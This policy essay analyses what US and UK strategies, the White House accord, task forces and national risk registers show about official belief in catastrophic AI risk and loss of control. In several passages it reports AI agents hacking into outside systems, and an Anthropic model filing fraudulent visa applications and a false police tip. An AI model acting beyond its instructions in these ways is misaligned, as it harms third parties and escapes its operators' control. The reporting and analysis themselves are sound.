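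But officials do not hold claims about competition to the same standard. The White House gave no measure of the American lead in AI, and the China commission published little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Doubts about the evidence seem to keep a claim out of these documents mainly when nobody with influence wants it included.

Acton writes that many people usually work on a national security strategy, and that the search for consensus removes controversial ideas, even some that the government later carries out. The 2025 strategy was an exception, reportedly written in large part by one official, Michael Anton. Eugene Rumer, also writing in Acton and colleagues, sees no sign that the bureaucracy contributed.

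The strategy went through little clearance, yet it did not mention catastrophe. The intelligence agencies had to agree on every word of their 2026 threat assessment and still wrote that humans must keep control of AI systems. These are only two cases, and Anton may not have thought catastrophe likely, but they suggest that clearance affects how strongly officials word a warning more than whether they give one.

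Governments may have another reason to avoid the subject. *Trust in artificial intelligence*, a study of American, Chinese and EU documents, examines how AI policies appeal to feelings as well as solve problems, and so give people "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are and what to expect. Promising to lead the world in AI serves that purpose better than admitting that nobody may be able to control it.

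### Which explanations survive

Concern about rivals can explain why competition is in these documents, provided that it includes economic rivalry and prestige as well as military danger. It does not explain why catastrophe is missing. The best explanation for that is that no powerful part of government has taken responsibility for the danger, and real disagreement among experts has contributed. Mandates explain much about the commissions but little about the strategies. Industry has probably done more to use the competition framing against regulation than to create it, and clearance explains the least.

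If this is right, catastrophic risk is most likely to enter these documents through weaponization, which agencies already work on. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a state worried about AI-designed pathogens might require safeguards at home that also protect everyone else. Biological arms control followed that course. The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969 for national security reasons, and the treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. Loss of control would be harder to introduce this way, because the first safeguards would have to restrict systems the same government is trying to build faster.

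## What public documents show about what governments believe

Government strategies and commissioned studies are weak evidence of what officials believe until one knows what else could explain them. A strategy may leave out catastrophic AI risk even when many officials worry about it, if no powerful part of the government has taken responsibility for that risk. Yet some people who argue about AI policy treat a strategy that omits loss of control as proof that officials dismiss the danger, and a contract for a study of human extinction as proof that they fear it.

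### What a sentence in a strategy may be for

Officials can use a public strategy for at least four purposes: to record an assessment, settle a bargain between agencies, send a message to allies and rivals, or send one to voters. The US strategies of 2025 and 2026 contain likely examples of all four, and CSIS describes them in its analysis of the defence strategy.

In December 2025 the White House called Iran "greatly weakened" by Israeli and American attacks. Seven weeks later the Pentagon added that Iran was rebuilding its conventional forces and might try to revive its nuclear programme. The administration had little to gain by qualifying its claim of success, so the officials who added this probably believed it.

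The wording on China looks more like a compromise. Internal debates about China reportedly delayed both strategies, because the administration was in trade talks with Beijing that autumn. The defence strategy calls for "respectful relations" and a "decent peace", but outsiders cannot tell how much of this language reflects defence officials' views rather than what trade negotiators would accept.

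The 2025 security strategy does not mention North Korea, although the United States has 24,000 troops in South Korea. CSIS analysts do not think this was an oversight, and read it partly as a message to South Koreans that they should rely more on their own forces. For voters, the defence strategy puts the homeland first and discusses the border at length, but CSIS estimates that homeland missions have used less than 1% of the available troops.

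An official who writes that America leads the world in AI may believe it, and may also want to worry Beijing, win customers in the Gulf and please voters. A warning about losing control of AI would serve none of these aims. Departments buying AI would object, foreign customers might hesitate, and voters might ask why the government was encouraging the technology. Officials who took the danger seriously would therefore have ordinary reasons to leave it out of public documents.

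### Whether strategies matter

Don Snider, a scholar who had served on the National Security Council staff under President Reagan, argued in the 1990s that a national security strategy is not a neutral planning document. He listed five purposes for it, none of which is to record what officials privately fear: explaining the President's vision to Congress, reaching foreign governments, reaching supporters at home, building agreement inside the executive branch, and advancing the President's wider agenda.

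Sceptics doubt that such documents achieve even this much. In a 2011 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner agreed with much of this, writing that strategies usually matter less than strategists think because countries judge each other mainly by their power and actions. But he argued that in uncertain times, a stated strategy helps foreign governments and a government's own officials interpret what it does. This seems to apply to AI, because a subsidized data centre looks much the same from outside whether the government wants prosperity, military superiority or a safe place to test models.

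According to CSIS, the current American strategies may matter more than most because President Trump's officials have a strong motive to follow them. He has chosen subordinates for their loyalty and fired people who appeared to contradict him. The relatively early release of the defence strategy also gave the department a framework for its next budget.

This dispute is about how much influence strategies have, which is poor evidence of whether their writers were sincere. Officials may faithfully carry out a strategy that omits what its writers feared most.

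### How much silence should count

Historians call it an argument from silence when someone concludes that an event did not happen because a source does not mention it. The philosopher Timothy McGrew analysed such arguments using probability in 2014 and found that they are often weak. They work only if the writer would probably have mentioned the event had it happened.

If a strategy doesn't mention catastrophic AI risk, that is only weak evidence that the officials behind it don't take the risk seriously. As an illustration, suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate that they do. Suppose also that officials who take the risk seriously would leave it out 80% of the time, for the reasons already given, and that other officials would leave it out 95% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the omission lowers the reader's estimate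 to about 46%.

If believers write 100 strategies and doubters write another 100, and 80 of the believers' strategies and 95 of the doubters' are silent, then believers wrote 80 of the 175 silent strategies, or 46%. Silence therefore lowers a reader's estimate of the chance that a believer wrote the strategy only slightly, from 50% to 46%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × (how often believers stay silent ÷ how often doubters do)

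Here the old odds are 1, and multiplying them by 0.80 ÷ 0.95 gives 0.84, which is again 46%. The table keeps the doubters' figure at 95% and changes only the believers' figure.

| How often believers stay silent | Estimate after silence | Estimate after a mention |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 94% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 80% | 46% | 80% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

Silence is strong evidence that believers are absent if believers would nearly always speak up, but it is no evidence if they stay silent as often as doubters do. A mention can be much stronger evidence than silence, as in the 80% row, because doubters so rarely make one. This assumes that doubters have little reason to raise the subject for show. If they mentioned it 20% of the time to please scientists or an ally, they would behave the same way as believers in that row, and a mention would not be evidence of belief.

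A few known cases suggest that governments often leave threats they take seriously out of their published strategies. Britain's 2025 strategy did not mention loss of control of AI, although the government was paying researchers to work on the problem at the time. The Pentagon reportedly planned around a Chinese seizure of Taiwan and then published a strategy that never mentions the island. These cases attract attention because they are surprising, so they may make such omissions seem more common than they are.

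Counting the documents that omit a subject also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Officials drafted the 2025 security strategy and the 2026 defence strategy together for the same President, and whatever kept a subject out of one probably kept it out of the other, so the second omission adds very little evidence. Applying the 0.84 twice, which gives 41%, would wrongly treat the two documents as independent.

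Paying for a study has to be assessed separately as evidence of belief. An official who was sure that a danger was real, or sure that it wasn't, would have less use for a study than one who was undecided, so the State Department's contract with Gladstone suggests interest in the question more than a settled view. The contract is also evidence about only one bureau. Suppose that a bureau that believed in the danger would order such a study 30% of the time, and one that doubted it would do so 10% of the time. The order would then raise a 50% estimate that this bureau believed in the danger to 75%, but it should barely change anyone's estimate of what the Secretary of State believed.

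### The Pentagon in January 2026

In January 2026, Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy memo. The defence strategy that followed two weeks later mentions AI only once. Someone who read only the defence strategy could easily conclude that the Pentagon had lost interest in AI as a weapon. Stacie Pettyjohn came close to that conclusion when she told DefenseScoop that "a strategy silent on technology is a strategy that cedes the innovation race".

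In the memo, the Department of War describes an "AI arms race" that it expects to continue for the foreseeable future. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three AI projects to speed up. The service chiefs and combatant commanders also had 30 days to appoint someone to lead the integration of AI, and each component had 60 days to submit plans for hiring AI specialists.

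Hegseth addressed the memo to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders, who needed instructions. The public defence strategy is also for Congress, allies and voters, and CSIS thinks the department was reluctant to take positions in it before the President did. Having a separate document on AI probably made it easier to leave AI out of the general one. When a specialized document exists, a subject's absence from the general strategy is therefore especially weak evidence of what a government believes.

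By the same reasoning, the omission of catastrophe from the memo is stronger evidence than its omission from the strategy. The memo is entirely about AI and gives orders to the people who will use it, so a warning about systems that escape control would clearly belong there. If a government that believed in this danger would omit the warning from such a document only half the time, its absence lowers a 50% estimate that the government believes in it to 34%. The estimate should probably stay somewhere above that, because the memo has a classified annex that could contain the warning. The remark about accepting the risks of "imperfect alignment" is too ambiguous to show whether the government holds this belief.

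### From the 2025 strategy to the White House accord

The National Security Strategy dated November 2025 treats AI only as an advantage for the United States to keep or use. But on 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments about controlling AI.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord. The companies promise to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models and to make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Here "alignment" can only have its technical meaning. Each company also promises an internal team to check its controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports.

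The accord is not legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the signatories say only that it may make sense "over time" to put the steps into law. It adds that President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from similar companies in 2023. The accord mostly states what the companies believe and will do, so Trump's signature shows that he was willing to endorse it, but not necessarily that he shares their worries.

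On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. His post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), says the force will protect Americans' interests, improve their lives and coordinate the government's efforts so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton has called AI both an opportunity and a threat, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. But he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

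Neither the accord nor the task force changed the administration's view of slowing AI development. Trump has argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, similarly said on 12 October that there was "no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries from advancing the technology if the United States held back, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

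The difference between the 2025 strategy and the accord has three possible explanations. Officials may have been worried in 2025 but left their concerns out of the strategy. They may have become worried in 2026, after AI agents broke into computer systems. Or their beliefs may have stayed the same while the politics changed, since congressional elections were five weeks away and an accord without penalties is an easy way to respond to public alarm.

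All three probably contributed. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 already had a section on controlling models, so somebody in the administration had thought about the problem before the strategy came out. But the promise about hacking closely matches what happened in the summer of 2026, so those incidents must explain much of it. None of this shows that the strategy concealed a fear of catastrophe. The accord covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which could all become catastrophic, but it does not mention extinction or a lasting loss of human control.

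At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted its charter and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The report's three subjects are cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Because the request comes from officials who report to the President, it is better evidence of what the top of government believes than the Gladstone contract was. But after such a summer, even doubters would probably have ordered a report. If believers would do so 90% of the time and doubters 70%, the order raises a 50% estimate that these officials are believers to only 56%.

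The administration has also made official vocabulary a worse guide to belief. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, though it does not apply to older documents. The new term will therefore suddenly become more common in federal documents that autumn, and "AI" may become less common, but neither change would mean that officials had changed their minds about machines that far surpass people.

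### What the hacking incidents changed in official language

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cyber security came before the public knew of the summer's incidents. The White House fact sheet on it, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly describes dangers posed by people or states. It warns of cyberattacks by adversaries and says the Attorney General is to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order also set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and stated that it should not be read as creating mandatory licensing. Officials were thus already concerned about the best models' abilities, mainly because of how people might use them.

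On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that one of its own agents had caused the break-in at Hugging Face. The first White House response was mild. Two days later an official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*.

The tone was much sharper by October, although the incident that prompted it did less damage. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing. An official said the department had processed none of them and that nobody had compromised its systems. Philadelphia police also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

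The force's leaders responded on 9 October with a statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) print in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The leaders referred to the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and said companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. They wrote that this "is not optional. It is a critical national security obligation." Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. But Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident.

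On 17 October, Clayton said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said the task force was considering mandatory reporting. Kupor wanted the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims itself.

Since June, officials had begun to speak of harm that a model does without any criminal or foreign agent directing it, and they held the developer responsible. They also now spoke of obligation instead of voluntary partnership, at least for reporting. Both changes bring official language closer to describing loss of control, but only a small and recoverable kind. The statement treats the incidents as fraud against government systems, with victims to compensate and faults to correct, and it ends with a promise that America will lead the world in super intelligence.

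The older language about people misusing AI also remains in use. When the Justice Department launched its own task force on 5 November, it promised to ensure that the technology is "not manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Misuse by people is the kind of case prosecutors know how to bring.

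### Better evidence than prose

A government that doubts a danger can write about it as easily as one that believes in it. In a 1997 article on how governments show that they mean what they say, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished sinking costs, which means spending something now that cannot be recovered, from tying hands, which means making it more damaging to back down later. Budgets and staff are mostly sunk costs, and legal duties tie hands. Each is better evidence of belief than a paragraph in a strategy, because a government that thought the danger imaginary would be less willing to commit to them.

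**Budgets** can show that a government seeks little money for something its strategy emphasises. The Biden administration's 2022 defence strategy stressed climate change, but by its own count the administration requested only $3 billion to $5 billion a year for it, according to CSIS. That was less than 1% of the defence budget. The January 2026 memo promises "substantial resources" for computing power without naming a sum. The most useful figure would be the share of a department's AI budget that goes to testing and controlling systems rather than buying them.

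All four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force also have demanding jobs running the intelligence community, the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and Pentagon research. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are members too. Their seniority suggests that the White House considers AI important, but senior officials cannot replace a technical staff like that of Britain's AI Security Institute.

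The January memo makes the office of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, responsible for the board that waives requirements slowing the adoption of AI. For the force, he is also to build the system through which laboratories warn the government about breaches and other failures. He can do both jobs sincerely, but if they conflict, his decisions will be better evidence of the administration's priorities than either document.

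Legal duties are stronger evidence of what a government believes when they carry penalties. Several American states now require AI developers to publish safety plans or report serious incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits. Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act with similar elements. But these laws and bills mainly show what legislators think, and the President has preferred voluntary arrangements.

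A government's use of its existing powers is also evidence of what it believes. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026) describes the administration's dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. One court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. In June the Commerce Department also reportedly put export controls on two of the company's models for 18 days. The administration was willing to punish Anthropic severely for limiting military use, but it issued only a warning in October when the company's model misused government systems. The comparison isn't entirely fair,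 because Anthropic reported those incidents itself and they did little harm, but it suggests that officials considered the limits on military use more urgent.

**Exercises** show whether anyone has rehearsed a response. The Pentagon's memo calls for simulations that keep its forces ahead of enemies that use AI, but its public text does not call for an exercise in which an American system stops obeying its operators. Such an exercise would show who has the authority to shut the system down, how long that takes, and what the forces would do without it.

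**Testimony** is still prose, but officials cannot choose all the questions. Clayton and Kupor made their remarks in television interviews, where they could mostly keep to their own themes. A legislator can ask directly whether the intelligence agencies have assessed the chance of losing control of an AI system, and can ask again if the answer is vague. When a peer asked a British minister a question of this kind in November 2025, she said that the government took the possibility of superintelligence seriously, which its strategy had not said. Silence is also more informative after a direct question. If being asked directly cut the rate at which believers stay silent from 80% to 20%, an evasive answer would lower a 50% estimate that a government holds the belief to 17%, whereas silence in a strategy would lower it only to 46%.

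## How strategies and commissioned reports reach national risk registers

A warning in a government document changes very little unless someone then writes a plan, hires a team or rehearses a response. Britain's National Risk Register is a good place to look for such changes because it shows which emergencies officials plan for and how serious they consider each one.

A strategy or study could affect a register in at least four ways. Risk assessors might adopt the priorities in a national security strategy, or a commissioned study might give them a scenario detailed enough to plan for. Legislators might require an assessment by law. A government might also fund work on a threat it has named, and the people it pays might then press for that threat to be included in the register. These effects are hard to prove, because whatever prompted a strategy could also have prompted a register entry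 a few months later.

### How a risk gets into the British register

The register is based on the classified National Security Risk Assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the lead department for each risk estimates its likelihood and impact, and expert panels with independent chairs review the results.

The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how risks are scored. Officials look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. They put likelihood in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and rate impact from minor to catastrophic. They rate a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, which planners call "disease X", as 5–25% likely and catastrophic in impact.

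The register already includes at least one event that has never happened, a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies, so loss of control over AI need not be excluded for lack of past cases. Disease X is a weaker precedent, because officials can estimate the chance of a new pandemic from earlier ones.

### Where officials put AI

AI first appeared in the register in August 2023, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). The government said AI might, for example, increase harmful misinformation and reduce economic competitiveness. Darren Jones, a Labour MP then in opposition, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and called for a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the risk. Jones later presented the 2026 edition to Parliament as a minister.

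The UK's National Risk Register focuses on acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, such as floods. Officials treat AI as a chronic risk, one that weakens the economy, security or way of life over years. In 2023 the Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of the register's main list to make it easier for emergency planners to use, and promised a separate process for them. The January 2025 edition listed 89 acute risks and still treated AI as a chronic risk.

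The UK Government published its *Chronic risks analysis* on 8 July 2025, two weeks after the national security strategy. The analysis covers 26 risks, and its four-page entry on AI concentrates on frontier models. The entry describes biased decisions, corrupted training data, disinformation, fraud, child abuse images, and job losses that could reduce tax revenue. The government expects AI to make cyberattacks easier for new attackers, and warns that an arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. A diagram of links to other risks includes the possibility that frontier AI might help someone design bioweapons.

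The entry does not mention loss of control. It comes closest in its definition of AI, which lists "outpacing safety measures" among the challenges of rapid progress. The entry also has no scores, because officials considered the register's probabilistic method less effective for slow, continuous risks and used workshops and scenarios instead.

The entry cites the AI Security Institute's work as an example of mitigation but does not name a department that owns the risk. The science department, which kept its own AI risk register, came closest to owning it in 2025.

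### The request to add loss of control

On 20 February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the minister, replied five days later but did not say whether it would. He said that officials kept all the risks under review, that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's AI register included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament).

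Jarvis thus confirmed that officials had considered such scenarios, although the 2025 strategy does not mention them. But hospitals and local councils plan from the National Risk Register, so a scenario that appears only in a department's own register is of little use to them.

His reply also relied on a doubtful classification. A country's growing dependence on AI is a chronic risk, but an AI agent disabling a payments network over a weekend would be an acute event by the government's own definition. A single technology can produce both kinds of risk. Climate change is similarly a chronic risk, but the register has an entry for heatwaves, which are acute events that it makes more likely.

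The next edition of the UK's National Risk Register came out on 14 July 2026 with 95 risks. Officials still classed AI as a chronic risk, although The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026) had reported the Foreign Secretary's warning eight days earlier. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water supplies and police systems, and linked them to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that officials rated the attack on data infrastructure as 5–25% likely, with a moderate impact and up to 200 deaths.

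AI has influenced the scored list mainly as a tool for attackers. Loss of control is not among the additions that the government described in its announcement and guide. Whenever officials update the register, each risk's owner must also show how AI and other chronic risks could make it worse. This brings AI into many more entries but does not require anyone to plan for an AI system that nobody is directing.

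The government prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services, whatever caused them. A defender of the register could argue that this makes such an entry unnecessary. The approach works well for getting water to people after a failure, but less well for ending the emergency. Responders might have to find copies of the AI system, cut off its computing power and get help from a developer in another country, and a general plan for power cuts doesn't cover those tasks.

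The clearest change since February came outside the register, after AI agents had broken into third-party companies' systems that summer. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told the House of Commons that the government would establish a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Narayan said Britain had to prepare for systems that "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". The announcement commits the government to emergency planning for a mild form of loss of control.

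Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the wider announcement contained few definite commitments, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Her criticism applies best to incident reporting and the cyber security bill, which ministers had only agreed to consider, whereas they did promise to set up the response capability. To plan for it, they will need to decide what counts as a major incident. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) put missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI safety.

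### The American follow-up

The United States has no public register like Britain's. The Department of Homeland Security completed a Strategic National Risk Assessment in 2011 but published only a summary, and FEMA's National Risk Index covers natural hazards.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 could have filled part of this gap. Besides the assessment that RAND wrote, it requires the Department of Homeland Security to add an annex to federal operational plans for disasters, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. The department must then lead a national exercise to test that strategy. It is unclear whether the department has done either.

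RAND's assessment would have been of little use for the annex's treatment of AI, because it marked response and recovery for AI as "not applicable". A plan for feeding people could still help after an AI disaster. The act requires a new assessment only every ten years, so RAND's sceptical chapter, based on research up to 2024, could remain the official assessment of AI into the 2030s.

### What the record shows about each route

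Good evidence that a strategy influenced a register would be a passage in the strategy that risk assessors cite, followed by a new entry or a changed score. The evidence from Britain is partial. In its updated Integrated Review of March 2023, the government promised a process for chronic risks, which the *Chronic Risks Analysis* delivered 28 months later. The strategy changed how officials assess AI, but in a way that kept AI out of the scored list.

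The AI entry also cites the 2025 strategy. The two documents came out two weeks apart, so officials must have worked on them at about the same time. The entry may have omitted loss of control because the strategy did, or the same reluctance to mention it may have affected both. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy found a gap between the strategy's commitments and the government's plans for delivering them, which is another reason not to expect the strategy to have much influence.

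The best evidence that commissioned studies influence risk registers is an outside recommendation that officials then adopted. A Royal Academy of Engineering review, led by Joan Cordiner, recommended separating chronic risks, including AI, from the others. Officials did so in 2023, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*. The university employs Cordiner and has an interest in stressing her influence, but the recommendation and the change match closely.

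RAND's 2025 study for the British government on loss-of-control emergencies seems to have had less effect on the register. Its subject was almost ideal for a new entry, and officials had nearly a year to use it before the 2026 edition. The study may have contributed to the response capability announced in October, but Narayan explained that plan by citing agents' growing ability to act on their own, which ministers could have learned about from the news.

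Influence on risk assessments is easiest to trace when it comes through a law. RAND assessed AI because Congress had named it in the 2022 act. The annex and the exercise would show whether this changed any preparations. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets the framework for emergencies. Ministers opened a consultation on it in July 2026 but consider it broadly fit for purpose.

The British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute got its money in April 2023, four months before AI appeared in the national risk register, so in this case the budget did not follow the naming of the threat. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain.

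Biological threats have a strategy, high scores in the register and far more money, including £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. This is consistent with budgets following official rankings, but Covid-19 could explain all three without any of them causing the others.

### Ministers and events as a common cause

Officials attribute most changes in the 2026 register to events. They added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, revised the entry on power cuts after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and removed the entry on disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain now relies on them less. The guide cites the national security strategy when discussing threats from other states, but does not give it as the reason for these changes.

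Events also seem to have changed the Prime Minister's priorities. When Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, AI was "largely peripheral" for him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. In November a cyberattack using AI tools disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and officials at the AI Security Institute wrote to him about the dangers. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the institute thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He made controlling AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20.

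The attack alone would probably have led to more spending on cyber defence. But the institute told Burnham about AI systems that build better AI systems, which nobody could have learned about from a disrupted benefits office. Events may determine when ministers pay attention, and bodies the government already funds may influence what they then worry about. If so, commissioned work can matter years after officials order it, even if no register cites it.

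It will be difficult to tell what caused any change in the next register. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that more than 125 British lawmakers already back a campaign for the government to recognize superintelligence as a national security threat. If officials add loss of control, the campaigners, the institute and RAND could all claim some credit, but the incidents of 2026 could also explain the change.

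### Industrial policy and emergency planning

Treating AI as a contest between countries could keep it out of emergency planning. If the main danger is falling behind, the remedy is more data centres, research and adoption, and the work goes to departments that promote industry. It would be awkward for such a department to own a loss-of-control risk, because it would have to write a worst-case scenario about a technology it was encouraging companies to use. Falling behind also happens gradually, so it belongs among chronic risks.

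Some of the British record fits this account. The 2023 register included reduced competitiveness among the AI risks, alongside misinformation. The science department was promoting AI while it held the loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis ended his answer to Mohamed by promising to protect citizens while making the most of AI's potential for growth. By November 2026 the government had moved science into a department that also covers business and trade.

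Climate change is the best evidence against the idea that AI was moved to the chronic list because ministers saw it as a competition. Officials also moved climate change to that list, and Civil Service World's *Climate change dropped from government risk register* reported its removal from the main one, but nobody attributes that move to competition. The rule separating chronic from acute risks, which a review by engineers had recommended, explains both moves. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* also describes many more of AI's harms than of its competitive benefits. The competition framing may have made departments less willing to own an acute AI risk, but proving that would take internal papers showing that a department refused to own one.

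US strategies clearly give competition priority over caution, and the small budget of the country's testing centre is consistent with that. But AI's place in the race with China can't be the whole explanation, because American officials also neglected planning for other catastrophes. Congress passed the 2022 act because it thought the government was unprepared for several of them.

Britain plans to hold its largest home defence exercise in decades in 2027. The scenario is classified, but the Cabinet Office says the exercise will test the government's readiness for hybrid attacks. Ministers and hundreds of officials will therefore probably practise responding to a hostile state, which may well use AI. The government has not announced a similar exercise for an AI system that no state controls.
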